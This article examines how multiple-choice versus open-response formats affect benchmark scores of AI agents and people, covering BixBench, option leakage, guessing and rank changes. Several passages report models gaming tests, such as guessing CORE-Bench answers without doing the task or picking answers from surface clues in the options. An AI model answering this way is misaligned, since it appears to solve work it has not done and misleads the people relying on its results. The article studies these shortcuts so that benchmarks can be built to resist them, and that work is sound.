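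Combined with nearest-option mapping, voting can even produce a correct answer that no run reached. Suppose an agent works on the strain 97 question five times and gets the following results, which the mapping model matches to the nearest of the four options:

| Run | Agent's result | Nearest option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.8% | **10.6%** |
| 2 | 11.2% | **10.6%** |
| 3 | 12.5% | **10.6%** |
| 4 | 29.9% | 29.8% |
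| 5 | 48.9% | 31.8% |

The correct option gets three of the five votes, so the agent is scored as correct. In open response, a strict judge model would mark all five answers wrong. Voting on the raw answers wouldn't help, because no two are the same. A researcher could group similar numbers before counting votes, but would have to decide how close numbers must be to count as the same answer.

A single-run score measures how often one run is right, which is what a scientist who plans to run an agent once needs to know. A five-run voting score is useful to someone who would pay for five runs and accept the most common result. A comparison between formats should use the same number of runs and the same voting rule for both.

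### Guessing without any options

Removing the options makes guessing harder, but some BixBench questions have so few plausible answers that an agent could still guess them in open response. One asks whether upregulation or downregulation of genes mainly drives the metabolic effects of a treatment, so a guess has about an even chance of being right. Another asks in which immune cell type a correlation is weakest and names the four candidates, so it has four options in either format. Several others ask for a count, and the correct answer is 0, 1 or 2.

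Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, developed a scale for this problem. They used language models to read the records of agents' runs and flag signs of four kinds of flaw, one of which was vulnerability to guessing. Human reviewers graded the same flaws from 0 to 3:

| Grade | Meaning for guessing |
|---|---|
| 0 | The task or the range of possible answers makes a correct guess extremely unlikely, as with a decimal number. |
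| 1 | A guess could work in principle but not reasonably in practice. |
| 2 | There are so few possible answers that random or partly informed guesses could earn a meaningful share of marks. |
| 3 | The record clearly shows the model guessing or inferring the answer instead of doing the task, and this is enough to find it. |

On this scale, the strain 97 question would probably get a 0 in open response, and the immune cell question a 2. The multiple-choice exam GPQA did badly. The automated reader gave most of its questions a 2 or higher.

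Mohl and colleagues also found guessable open answers in CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published papers. The answer is often a label, an axis or a colour from a plot, with few realistic choices. In some runs, models gave a p-value as "<0.05", the usual threshold for statistical significance, and were right without completing the task. The grading instructions quote a model that couldn't read a plot, saw that the dataset contained only two countries, and decided to guess Colombia.

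The automated readers were better at spotting guessing than at spotting most other flaws, but they still needed checking. The GPT-5.4 reader caught an estimated 93% of the cases that human reviewers confirmed, but it also wrongly flagged about 14% of the sound runs. The Claude Sonnet 4.6 reader caught only 44% of the confirmed cases. These estimates are based on 79 runs that people checked by hand.

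A run record can also show how an agent reached its answer, which a score can't. Two agents might both answer "CD14" to the immune cell question, one after calculating all four correlations and the other after its code crashed. Both would get the mark, but only the second would deserve a 3.

Correct guesses on open-response questions would slightly lower the BixBench estimate. Suppose an agent guesses correctly on 5% of the open questions it can't solve. An open-response score of 48.8% would then mean it had solved about 46.1% of the questions, and the predicted forced-choice score would fall from 61.6% to 59.6%. The 5% is only an illustration, since nobody has published a guessing rate for BixBench's open questions. A researcher could measure the rate by giving an agent the open questions without the data files.

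## Tests that show only the answer options

A test-taker can sometimes find the right option without reading the question. In one thermodynamics question from MMLU-Pro, a ten-option exam covering many academic subjects, nine options have the unit J/K, and the correct one is just "0". This is an example of *option leakage*, meaning information in the options that helps a test-taker find the correct one without doing the intended work.

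Researchers measure option leakage by showing a model only the answer options, without the question, and comparing its accuracy with chance. If the options contain no clues to the correct answer, the model should do no better than random guessing.

### Training a model on the options alone

Chandak and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to pick the correct answer from the options alone. This extra training on examples meant the model could learn what correct answers tend to look like in each benchmark. If a benchmark had its own training questions, they used those. Otherwise, they trained on a random half of the test questions and measured accuracy on the other half.

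The last column of the table shows their results corrected for guessing, which makes benchmarks with different numbers of options easier to compare.

| Benchmark | Options | Chance | Accuracy from options alone | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (57 academic subjects) | 4 | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder version of MMLU) | 10 | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level knowledge) | 10 | 10% | 34% | 27% |
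| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10 | 10% | 51% | 46% |
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 2 | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| GoldenSwag (everyday situations) | 4 | 25% | 93% | 91% |

Two of these benchmarks were made to fix older ones. TruthfulQA's developers released version 2, which has one wrong option instead of three, after other researchers showed that picking the odd one out worked well on the original. GoldenSwag is a cleaned-up subset of HellaSwag. Models could score up to 70% on HellaSwag without seeing the question. Prompted models scored lower on GoldenSwag, but the fine-tuned model scored higher than its 87% on HellaSwag.

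Without fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro when shown just the options. This figure is a better guide to how much leakage would help the model in an ordinary test, since it would not normally have trained on the benchmark's options. The 41% better measures the clues in the benchmark, though a different classifier might find more.

### How models choose without a question

Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) used prompting alone in an earlier study, *Artifacts or Abduction*. They gave four open models only the answer options from three benchmarks. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model beat a baseline that always picks the most common answer letter, by as much as 33 points.

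The researchers then tested three explanations. To check for memorisation, they showed each question with blank options or with four copies of the correct answer, so that only a model that had memorised the correct letter could do well. The models almost never beat the baseline. Next, the researchers had the models judge each option separately. On MMLU and on ARC, a school science exam, the models did worse this way than when they saw the options together, which suggests that they had been comparing the options.

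Finally, they asked the models to guess the missing question and then answer it. In 43 cases, one model, LLaMA-2, wrote a question that one of the options could answer and then picked the correct option. In 42% of these cases, its question had the same meaning as the original. When it picked a wrong option, its question never matched the original.

Newer models are better at answering from the options alone. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, tested 12 such models, and GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC without seeing the questions. They also read the reasoning that three of the models wrote before answering. Some of it relied on superficial clues, but the models also recalled facts, ruled out false statements and tried to infer the missing question. When a model guessed the question and then picked the correct answer, its guess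 matched the original question 83% of the time on ARC, compared with 9% when it picked a wrong answer. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model chose its answer, although the reasoning in this study passed several consistency checks.

The paper argues that success with only the answer options is not always a flaw, because working out the missing science question takes some knowledge of science. This defence works for exams that test knowledge, but not for data analysis, where working out the question doesn't give the result.

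### Why machine-written options seem to leak more

MMLU-Pro's developers used GPT-4 Turbo to write extra distractors, which raised the number of options from four to ten. Chandak and colleagues' model scored slightly higher on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU, even though more options should make guessing harder. It scored highest, 61%, on a version of MMLU in which a tool called YourBench used a language model to write the questions and all the options. The benchmarks differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that machine writing caused the higher scores.

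One likely cause is mixed authorship. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) reports that distractors from different language models resemble one another but differ from human-written ones. If a person writes the correct answer and a model writes the distractors, the correct answer may stand out by its style. HellaSwag was built this way, and of the three benchmarks in *Artifacts or Abduction*, its options revealed the most about the correct answer.

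Models can also leave simpler clues. When GPT-4o generated 1,000 questions for *Savaal* (2025), a system that makes quizzes from documents, it put the correct answer at B 73.3% of the time. Shuffling the options removes that clue, but not differences in wording or length.

Some machine-written options appear to reveal little about the correct answer. *SciCustom* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 on 500 generated science questions, showing it the options and a simplified question but not the supporting context. It scored 22%, close to random guessing. But the model was only prompted, and Qwen3-4B's results on MMLU-Pro show that a prompted model can miss clues that a trained one learns to use.

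### Clues on the surface of an exam

Leakage also occurs in exams written for people. García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues (2026), in *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models*, studied 839 four-option questions from the Spanish exams for specialist training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. They trained a simple classifier on three exams at a time and tested it on the fourth. The classifier used 11 surface features, such as an option's length, position, and whether it contained a number or an absolute word like "always".

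The classifier picked the correct option 34.4% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Always picking the longest option did just as well, at 34.6%, so nearly all the leakage came from length. One of the classifier's features measured how many words an option shared with the question, so the test did not use the options alone.

Tests based on simple features, such as option length, can miss clues that a language model finds. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) reports results on 11,990 four-option questions from Ukraine's exam for judges. The longest option was correct 27.8% of the time, while Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 38.3% when shown only the options. In one distractor about what children under 14 may do, "various everyday transactions" replaces the law's "minor everyday transactions". A model that has learned the legal phrase can reject this distractor, which a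 classifier that measures length can't do.

### Whether models use the clues when they see the question

An option-only test shows that a model *can* answer a question from its options, but not that it does so when it also has the question. Chandak and colleagues give an example in which Gemma 3 27B had both the thermodynamics question and its options. The model calculated 2.88 J/K and picked the nearest option, 3.2 J/K, so it got the question wrong despite the clue in the options.

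Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, tested this with contrast sets. They searched six commonsense benchmarks for pairs of questions in which the correct answer to each question was also a wrong option for the other. They turned each pair into two questions with the same two options, such as "the sun" and "the rain", but different correct answers.

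Twelve models ranked almost the same on these 820 questions, where clues in the options don't help, as they did on the original questions. Kendall's tau, which equals 1 when two rankings are identical, was about 0.9. If some models had owed their high ranks to such clues, they should have fallen in the rankings.

García-Hidalgo and colleagues also found no clear sign that models relied on surface clues. The 12 model configurations they tested averaged 93.2% on questions the classifier solved and 91.7% on the rest, and no clear difference remained after they adjusted for how hard human candidates found each question. But scores this high left little room for a difference to appear.

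The contrast-set result may not hold for newer models, since the 12 models tested were from 2024 or earlier. *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters*, which covers 27 models and 15 benchmarks, reports that models trained to reason are especially good at using the answer options, even when they are also shown the question.

### Finding and removing leaky questions

Deleting the questions that one model can answer from the options alone does not necessarily stop other models from doing the same. Ovcharov tried this on the Ukrainian exam. He gave Haiku 4.5 only the options for each question, in eight random orders, and removed the questions it got right at least five times. Haiku scored 20.4%, below chance, on the 8,128 questions that remained. But GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, still scored 51.5% on them without the question text, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 49.3%.

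An option-only score also needs a correction for position. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2% on the filtered questions mostly because it picked A 92% of the time and A was the correct answer 29% of the time. Without the correction, its score could be mistaken for a sign of mild leakage. The score expected from a model's preference for certain positions is the share of its picks at each position multiplied by the share of correct answers at that position, summed over all positions. For Llama, this is 28.7%, so the content of the options accounts for only half a point. GPT-5.6 had almost no position preference, so about 26 points of its score came from content.

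Another method is to place the correct answer in each of the four positions in turn and average the four scores. A model whose choices don't depend on the content will average exactly 25%, whichever letter it picks most often.

Ovcharov also replaced the distractors with correct answers to other questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's option-only score fell from 38.6% to 16.8%. The options still leak information, because a score far below chance means the model's choice is wrong more often than a random guess, and a test-taker could gain by avoiding it.

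Options that mean nothing without the question worked much better. In LEXam, a set of Swiss law exams, the options in the four-choice questions refer to numbered statements in the question, as in "i and iii". GPT-5.6 scored 22.8% on these without seeing the question. A data-analysis question could similarly ask which of four labelled samples has the most changed genes, with the sample labels as options.

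Question writers can also fix individual questions whose options give away the answer. In their 2025 study, Balepur and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only the options car engine, refrigerator, frying pan and glass bottle. The model picked the car engine because it was the only item not found in a kitchen. That was the correct answer to the hidden question, which asked what best demonstrates a reaction that releases heat. When the researchers replaced the car engine with a gas stove, the model picked the glass bottle, which was wrong.

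### How numbers can give away the answer

Many data-analysis questions have numerical options, and differences in rounding can reveal the correct one. The correct answer usually comes from running code, while someone makes up the distractors. If the options are 0.05, 0.1, 0.0427 and 0.2, the extra digits suggest that 0.0427 is the computed value. Models can use such clues, and one in the 2025 study picked 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. Shallow clues like this led to wrong answers more often than the other strategies did, so they are not reliable on every test.

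The size of the numbers can also be a clue. If three options are between 10 and 20 and the fourth is 40,000, a model may discard the outlier, which raises its chance of guessing correctly from 25% to 33%. Question writers may also create distractors by raising and lowering the correct number, which leaves the correct answer in the middle. If the correct answer is never the largest or smallest of four numbers, guessing between the middle two gives a score of 50% on average.

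The BixBench capsule with the strain 97 question fits this last pattern. When the options are sorted from smallest to largest, the correct answer is second in four of the capsule's five questions and third in the other. Always picking the second-smallest number would score four out of five without any data, while Weidener and colleagues' agent scored one out of five in forced choice.

If keys were placed at random, they would avoid both extremes in all five questions about 3% of the time. But a rule that fits five questions is easy to find after seeing the answers, and at least one other BixBench question has its highest option as the key. Testing the rule on every numerical question in the benchmark would take a few lines of code.

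Distractors based on common errors, which Panigrahi and colleagues ask for, can also reveal the correct answer if each is one mistake away from it. For example, if a gene's expression quadruples after treatment, the correct change on a base-2 logarithmic scale is 2. An analyst who swaps treatment and control gets −2, one who forgets the logarithm gets 4, and one who uses the natural logarithm gets 1.39. A model could pick 2 without seeing the question by noticing that it is the only option one mistake away from all the others.

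Replacing 1.39 with 0.25, the result of both swapping the groups and forgetting the logarithm, removes this clue. Each of the four numbers is then one mistake away from two others, so the pattern of errors no longer identifies the key.

### Running the test on agent benchmarks

If a benchmark shows its options to the agent, as LAB-Bench does, researchers can give the agent the options without the question or the figure. BixBench needs a different version of the test because only its mapping model receives the options. Researchers could give the mapping model the four options with an empty agent reply and make it choose one. Its accuracy would estimate the score an agent can get in forced choice without doing any analysis.

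The same test would help explain why Qwen3-32B scored 38.5% on BixBench without the data files. The model had the questions and the options, so its score could reflect background knowledge, leakage or both. If it scored about as well from the options alone, leakage could account for most of its advantage over chance. If it scored near chance, about 25%, the advantage would depend on having the question.

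BixBench's 205 questions are too few for fine-tuning to work well, so simple rules and prompted frontier models are more practical. A trained classifier should be tested on capsules left out of its training data, because questions from one capsule may share an author and a style. García-Hidalgo and colleagues held out whole exams in the same way.

Filters that developers already use may remove some questions whose options reveal the answer. Panigrahi and colleagues, for example, automatically removed questions that language models could answer from prior knowledge, which probably removed some of these too. Ovcharov's results suggest that stronger models could still find clues in the remaining questions, so he recommends filtering with models from several companies. He also recommends publishing each model's option-only score, corrected for position, beside its ordinary score.

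## The same material asked in both formats, of people and of AI models

Option-only tests show how well an agent can pick the right answer from the options alone, but not how far its score would fall without the options. To find out, researchers ask the same questions, or similar ones, in both formats. They usually find that students score higher on multiple choice but rank in much the same order. The ranking of AI models changes more, though most of these comparisons also changed something besides the format.

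### When people take both kinds of test

*Effects of response format on achievement and aptitude assessment results* (Breuer, Scherndl and Ortner, 2023) combined 102 studies of people. Scores on open and closed questions had an average correlation of 0.67, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.57 to 0.76. A correlation of 0 means that scores in one format don't help predict scores in the other, and 1 means that they predict them perfectly.

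Measurement error alone keeps such correlations below 1. Suppose each test has a reliability of 0.8, meaning that two parallel versions would correlate at 0.8. Two tests of the same ability would then correlate at only 0.8. An uncorrected correlation of 0.67 would correspond to about 0.84 between the abilities themselves, which is high but still allows for some real difference between the formats.

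In a conference abstract, Breuer, Scherndl and Ortner list several factors that influenced test results, including the test-takers' motivation and whether both formats used the same question text. They report that people solved more questions on average in closed formats, and that men scored higher than women in those formats. The gap between men and women could come from how people take tests, such as their willingness to guess, as well as from what they know.

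Studies that keep the questions the same give the clearest comparison. *On the equivalence of constructed-response and multiple-choice tests* (1977) used two sets of mathematical reasoning questions and two sets of verbal comprehension questions, with each set written in three formats: open response, ordinary multiple choice, and multiple choice in which pupils cross out the options they believe are wrong. The 199 eighth-grade pupils took all 12 resulting tests. The results showed little sign of a format effect in mathematics and weak evidence that the open verbal questions measured something different.

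The closest human parallel to a BixBench question is probably in Bridgeman (1993), *A Comparison of Open-Ended and Multiple-Choice Question Formats for the Quantitative Section*. Bridgeman took mathematics questions from the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate school, removed the answer options and had people enter their own numbers on a machine-readable grid. Some questions produced different results in the two formats, but total scores in both had "remarkably similar" patterns of correlation with other test scores and with university grades. Unlike Breuer and colleagues, Bridgeman found no significant difference in the format's effect between men and women, and none between ethnic groups.

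Open questions can also add little to a test that already has multiple choice. Lukhele, Thissen and Wainer (1993), in *On the Relative Value of Multiple-Choice, Constructed Response, and Examinee-Selected Items*, analysed Advanced Placement exams in chemistry and American history, which let students choose some of their open questions. Using item response theory, they found that the open section provided little information beyond the multiple-choice section. Knowing only which open questions a student had chosen was almost as informative as knowing the marks for the answers.

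"Information" in this kind of analysis means how precisely a test places someone on a scale of ability. An open-response section can add little information and still require a skill that multiple choice doesn't, such as building an argument about a historical event. The result only means that students who did well on one section mostly did well on the other.

Schult and Sparfeldt (2016) found a similar pattern in PIRLS and TIMSS, two large international school tests. Scores from each format correlated at about 0.5 with German pupils' school grades, and the correlations for the two formats differed by no more than 0.02. In reading, multiple choice measured pupils near the average more precisely, while open questions were more reliable for very weak and very strong pupils. Since neither format was clearly better overall, they recommend also considering what each costs to write, run and mark.

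Smaller studies of school and factual knowledge have similar results. *Which form of assessment provides the best information about student performance* reports that chemistry students generally do better on multiple choice than on short answers, but the difference is quite small once the questions are matched for difficulty. *Stop Worrying about Multiple-Choice* concludes that fact knowledge "does not change with response format". Its experiments used questions such as "What is the capital of Sweden?" with four options, with an empty box, and with an empty box plus a hint, which was the first letter of the answer or, for numbers, a range.

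None of the people in these studies had to analyse a dataset for an hour before answering. The studies support multiple choice as a cheap way to rank students on school subjects, but they don't show that it measures the ability to do research.

### Why the order can stay the same when scores change

The correlation between two sets of scores does not depend on their average levels. Suppose three students can solve 20%, 50% and 80% of the questions on a test, and guess at random among four options on the rest. By the guessing formula, their expected multiple-choice scores are 40%, 62.5% and 85%. The group's average rises from 50% to 62.5%, but the students stay in the same order and the correlation between the two sets of scores is exactly 1.

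The order changes only if some test-takers gain more from the options than their ability would predict. A simple model shows when this matters. Let each score be the sum of a general ability, which counts in both formats, and a skill specific to the format, such as eliminating wrong options. If the general abilities have a standard deviation of σ_a, the format skills have a standard deviation of σ_f in each format, and all of these are independent, then the correlation between the formats is:

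r = σ_a²/(σ_a² + σ_f²)

In a school class whose general ability varies by 15 points and whose format skills vary by 5, the correlation between scores in the two formats is 225/250, or 0.9. In a group of leading AI models with the same variation in format skills, but whose general ability varies by only 5 points, the correlation falls to 25/50, or 0.5. The options affect each test-taker as much as before, but they change the ranking far more often because the test-takers are closer in ability.

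Skill at answering in a particular format may also vary more among models than among students. Students in one school system have mostly practised on the same kinds of exam, but one developer may train a model on many multiple-choice questions while another concentrates on conversation or writing code. A model's training data might also include a benchmark's questions and answer letters, which would help it more in multiple choice than in open response.

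The choice of models therefore affects how well the formats appear to agree. A comparison that includes both very small models and the best available ones will probably show a high correlation between formats, even if they disagree about which of the top five models is best. People choosing an agent usually care about which of the top models is best.

### Mathematics problems with and without options

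Chandak and colleagues compared the formats question by question on the hardest level of MATH, a set of mathematics problems that also exists in a multiple-choice version. A rule-based program can reliably check whether free answers to these problems are correct. They tested one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to see how often its multiple-choice marks agreed with the correctness of its free answers.

They measured agreement with *Scott's π*, which allows for the agreement that two sets of marks would reach by chance:

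π = (P_o − P_e)/(1 − P_e)

P_o is the share of questions on which the two marks agree. P_e is the agreement expected by chance, q² + (1 − q)², where q is the average share of answers marked correct across the two sets. A π of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

For multiple choice against true correctness, π was only 0.26. Chandak and colleagues also report that 85% of the disagreements were questions that the model got right only in multiple choice, and that the model's accuracy on free answers was about 52%. These three figures are enough to reconstruct roughly what happened on every 100 questions:

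| | Right in multiple choice | Wrong in multiple choice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free answer right | 47 | 5 | 52 |
| Free answer wrong | 29 | 19 | 48 |
| Total | 76 | 24 | 100 |

The marks agree on 66 questions in this table. The average share marked correct is 64%, so chance agreement is 0.64² + 0.36², or about 54%, which gives a π of 0.26.

Random guessing can't account for this. With four options, guessing on the 48 questions the model failed would add about 12 correct answers, for a multiple-choice score of 64%. Agreement would be 88% and π would be about 0.75. In the reconstruction, the model picks the right option on 29 of those 48 questions, or 60%. Seeing the options helped it far more than blind guessing would, perhaps because it could discard impossible values or redo its calculation when its result wasn't listed.

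Verification, in which the model judges one option at a time, gave an accuracy of about 50%, almost the same as the free answers. But π was only 0.43, which means the two formats disagreed on about 28 of every 100 questions. The accuracies were similar because errors in both directions mostly cancelled out, so the averages alone would have made the formats look interchangeable.

An older method, called *cloze*, did worst. The model sees only the question, and the researcher calculates the probability the model assigns to each option as a continuation of the text. Taking the most probable option as the model's answer gave a π of 0.07, so the marks were almost unrelated to whether the model could solve the problem. The method may have done so badly because the model can't reason in writing before it answers.

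Chandak and colleagues' low π values reflect ordinary variation between attempts as well as the effect of the options. A grading program and the rule-based checker both score the same free answer, which favors agreement, but a multiple-choice mark comes from a new attempt at the problem with a different prompt. A model that often succeeds on one attempt and fails on the next would show some disagreement even if both attempts used open response. Giving the model each open question twice, in slightly different words, would show how large the variation between attempts is.

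### Exam questions that still work without their options

Science exams are harder to compare across the two formats because so many of their questions can't be answered without the options. Chandak and colleagues therefore had to drop more than half of the questions overall. They kept only the 493 questions from MMLU-Pro and 126 of the 198 in GPQA-Diamond that two people both judged usable.

On the 126 GPQA-Diamond questions, removing the options lowered scores by more than 20 points across the tested models, and the best model reached 60% without them. The guessing formula predicts that a model that can solve 60% of four-option questions will score 70% in multiple choice. Guessing therefore accounts for about 10 points of that model's drop, and at least 10 points must have other causes.

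Recognising a familiar answer, eliminating poor options and retrying after a mismatch could all contribute. So could strict marking, since a free answer counts as correct only if it means the same as the one reference answer. The two people who checked the questions removed the most obvious ones with several right answers, but they weren't experts in every subject.

The models' order also changed. Chandak and colleagues ranked 17 models in both formats, and some of the changes in rank were statistically significant. Small commercial chat models such as GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude 3.5 Haiku ranked higher in open response. On MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 27B and a version of Llama 70B trained on DeepSeek R1's outputs fell considerably. On GPQA-Diamond, WizardLM 2 and Llama 4 Scout were among the models that fell the most.

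Chandak and colleagues suggest that developers tune the commercial models for conversation, where nobody supplies answer options, while some open models owe their reputation to multiple-choice benchmarks. This would be a difference in format skills like the one described above. But they proposed this explanation after seeing the result, and the commercial models differ from the others in many other ways.

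The smaller movements mean little. With 126 questions, a score of 60% has a standard error of about 4.4 points, so models a few points apart could swap places on a new set of similar questions.

### Medical cases with and without a list of diagnoses

*The Performance of DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 in Complex Medical Scenarios* (Bajwa, Hoyt and colleagues, 2026) found much smaller drops on 162 cases from the professional medicine part of MMLU-Pro, each with up to ten options. In one, a 47-year-old man arrives at hospital with sudden chest pain, a heart murmur and weak pulses in his legs, and the options include a heart attack, a torn aorta and a blood clot in the lung. The open version kept the patient's description but left out the options and the closing question.

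DeepSeek R1 fell from 140 correct answers (86.4%) to 131 (80.9%), and Gemini 3 Pro fell from 147 (90.7%) to 144 (88.9%). Neither drop was statistically significant.

Random guessing raises a score less with ten options than with four. If DeepSeek R1 could solve 80.9% of the cases, guessing on the rest would add about 2 percentage points with ten options and almost 5 with four.

The totals hide changes in both directions. Bajwa and colleagues report how many cases each model got wrong in both formats, so we can work out the other combinations:

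| Model | Right in both | Right only with options | Right only without options | Wrong in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 126 | 14 | 5 | 17 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 136 | 11 | 8 | 7 |

Each model's mark changed on 19 of the 162 cases (12%). For Gemini 3 Pro, the changes almost cancelled out, leaving a net drop of three cases.

The researchers used the *McNemar test*, which uses only the cases where the two marks differ. If the format made no difference, each model's 19 changed marks would be equally likely to go in either direction. Gemini's split of 11 to 8 would be common by chance. DeepSeek's split of 14 to 5 would be less common, with a p-value of 0.07. That is weak evidence of a real drop, and it doesn't show that the options made no difference. A study would need about 300 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of this size at this rate of changed marks.

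Bajwa and colleagues also changed the instructions between formats. For multiple choice, they told the model to act as "a medical consultant" and select the most likely option. For the open version, they told it to act as "a senior clinician" and give a diagnosis and a list of other possible diagnoses. Nine of the cases were about statistics, for which a request for a diagnosis makes little sense. Gemini 3 Pro got all nine right with options and seven without them.

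The researchers ran both models by hand through the website of Perplexity, an AI search company. They gave Gemini the multiple-choice cases in January 2026 and the open ones in February. If the company updated the model or its settings in between, the results would mix the effect of that update with the effect of the format.

The answer key may matter even more than the instructions. Three doctors on the team reviewed the open answers and judged 17 of Gemini 3 Pro's 18 errors to be clinically reasonable answers that differed from the key. Counting those 17 as correct would raise its open score to 161 out of 162, and the comparison would then favour open response by more than 8 points.

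That adjusted comparison wouldn't be fair either, unless the doctors reviewed the multiple-choice errors just as generously. But it shows that open response can lower a score because it allows good answers that the question writer didn't think of. Multiple choice avoids this by limiting the model to the writer's options.

### Two formats for single-cell analysis

The evidence so far comes from exams, but Panigrahi and colleagues tested agents on data analysis, using their 50 open and 50 multiple-choice questions about single-cell biology. They used a biomedical agent called Biomni and changed the language model that planned and wrote the code, while keeping the agent's tools and surrounding software the same. A judge model rated the open answers from 1 to 5.

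The table lists seven models in order of their open ratings. *Recall* is the share of correct options that the agent selected, and *precision* is the share of its selected options that were correct. These can differ from accuracy because some questions have several correct options.

| Model | Open rating (1–5) | Multiple-choice accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 2.58 | 44% | 85% | 66% |
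| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.08 | 42% | 52% | 47% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking version | 1.85 | 46% | 65% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 1.68 | 18% | 59% | 45% |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.57 | 42% | 65% | 61% |
| MedGemma-27B | 1.53 | 20% | 42% | 38% |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.47 | 40% | 60% | 56% |

GPT-4o came fourth in open response but last in multiple choice. Claude 4 Sonnet clearly led in open response but came second in multiple choice. The two rankings have a correlation of about 0.6, where 1 would mean the same order. With only seven models, a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance.

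Much of GPT-4o's poor result seems to come from a scoring rule that gives no credit for a partly correct selection. GPT-4o selected 59% of the correct options, more than GPT-OSS-120B did, although GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy was more than twice as high. GPT-4o must often have found a correct option but added a wrong one or left out another correct one. It would rank fifth by recall instead of last. Because the scoring rule has nothing to do with whether an agent sees options, GPT-4o's result does not prove that the formats measure different abilities.

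Both of GPT-4o's rankings also depend on small differences. It answered 9 of 50 multiple-choice questions correctly (18%), and MedGemma's accuracy is equivalent to 10 of 49, so two more correct answers would have moved GPT-4o out of last place. In open response, only 0.15 points on the five-point scale separate fourth place from sixth. The large gap is in multiple choice, between GPT-4o and MedGemma and the other models, which all scored 40% or more.

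GPT-4o also judged the open answers, including its own. A judge model may give higher ratings to answers written in its own style, which would have raised GPT-4o's open rating. Panigrahi and colleagues compared its ratings with those of two other judge models, and all three judges ranked the top three models in the same order. GPT-4o wasn't among those three, so this check can't rule out that it overrated its own answers.

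More importantly, the two sets contain different questions. Panigrahi and colleagues wrote both from the same pool of 41 verified findings, but they didn't make the multiple-choice questions by adding options to the open ones. They deliberately made the open questions less specific and filtered the two sets separately. A model could do better on one set because those questions happen to suit its knowledge of a tissue or a disease. The sets are also scored on different scales, so we can't work out how many points the options were worth by subtracting a rating of 1.68 from an accuracy of 18%.

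They also compared three complete agents, all using Claude 4 Sonnet, on a smaller set of 22 open and 18 multiple-choice questions. On the open questions, FutureHouse's BixBench agent was rated 2.34 and Biomni 2.31. Biomni led in multiple choice by 50% to 44%, a difference of one question. An agent called CellVoyager came last in both formats, partly because it was worse at repairing its own code, a weakness that changing the answer format is unlikely to offset if the code fails often enough.

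### A large drop with several causes

The largest reported drop in accuracy on a biology benchmark is the least informative about the effect of format. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) replaced LAB-Bench, the multiple-choice biology benchmark, with more than 1,900 new tasks. Accuracy fell by 26 to 46 points, for every model tested and in every group of tasks that the two benchmarks share.

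Besides removing the answer options, the new benchmark changed the tasks. In LAB-Bench, an agent answered a question about a scientific figure by looking at an image of it. In the new benchmark's default setting, the agent must find the right paper and locate the figure in it before answering a newly written question. Questions about laboratory protocols now involve longer and more complex procedures. A multiple-choice question about one aspect of a DNA cloning experiment has become a request to design the whole experiment, and a program checks the design by simulation.

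Laurent and colleagues attribute the drop to all of these changes together, naming both open response and the more realistic setting. They wanted a harder and more useful benchmark, so they did not need to change one thing at a time. But quoting the 26 to 46 points as the effect of removing answer options greatly overstates what the comparison can show.

One part of the benchmark does separate the causes. Laurent and colleagues prepared three open-response versions of each figure and table question, giving the agent an image of the figure, the whole paper, or only the question. Scores fell from each version to the next. The question and the answer format stayed the same, so the change in setting must have caused the fall. At least part of the overall drop is therefore unrelated to the answer options.

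A more difficult setting doesn't always lower scores. For some models with tools, the cloning tasks seemed easier when the long DNA sequences came in a file than when they were in the prompt. So we can't isolate the effect of the format by assuming that every other change in LABBench2 lowered scores by a fixed amount and subtracting those amounts.

The benchmark contains material for a better comparison. Some of its literature questions came from LAB-Bench and were reworded where necessary to work without answer options. Running the same models on both versions of these questions would keep the topic, the source paper and most of the wording the same.

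### A clean comparison for analysis agents

No published comparison has given an analysis agent the same data question with and without visible options while keeping everything else the same. BixBench comes close because it uses the same questions in both formats. But its agents never see the options, so the 15.6-point gap that Weidener and colleagues found comes entirely from how the answers were marked.

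The strain 97 question shows what a clean test could look like. Every version would use the same data, the same agent, the same tools and the same limits on time and computing. Four versions would separate the main ways in which options can raise a score:

| Version | What the agent sees | How the answer becomes a mark |
|---|---|---|
| Open | The question | A fixed tolerance around 10.6% |
| Converted | Nothing new; the test reuses the open answers | A fixed rule picks the nearest of the four options |
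| Described | The question, plus "a percentage to one decimal place" | The same tolerance as in the open version |
| Visible | The question and all four options | The agent's chosen option |

Comparing the open and converted versions would measure the effect of marking alone, because both use the same answers. Using a fixed rule instead of a mapping model would prevent the unexplained choices that appeared in the strain 97 capsule. A person or a model would still need to match answers given in words to an option.

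The described version controls for the fact that options reveal what sort of answer the question writer wants. It resembles the hints in *Stop Worrying about Multiple-Choice*. If a description of the answer raised scores as much as visible options did, the problem would be vague questions, which benchmark developers could fix by adding a sentence. Any further gain in the visible version would have to come from the candidate answers, through guessing, elimination or checking a result against the list.

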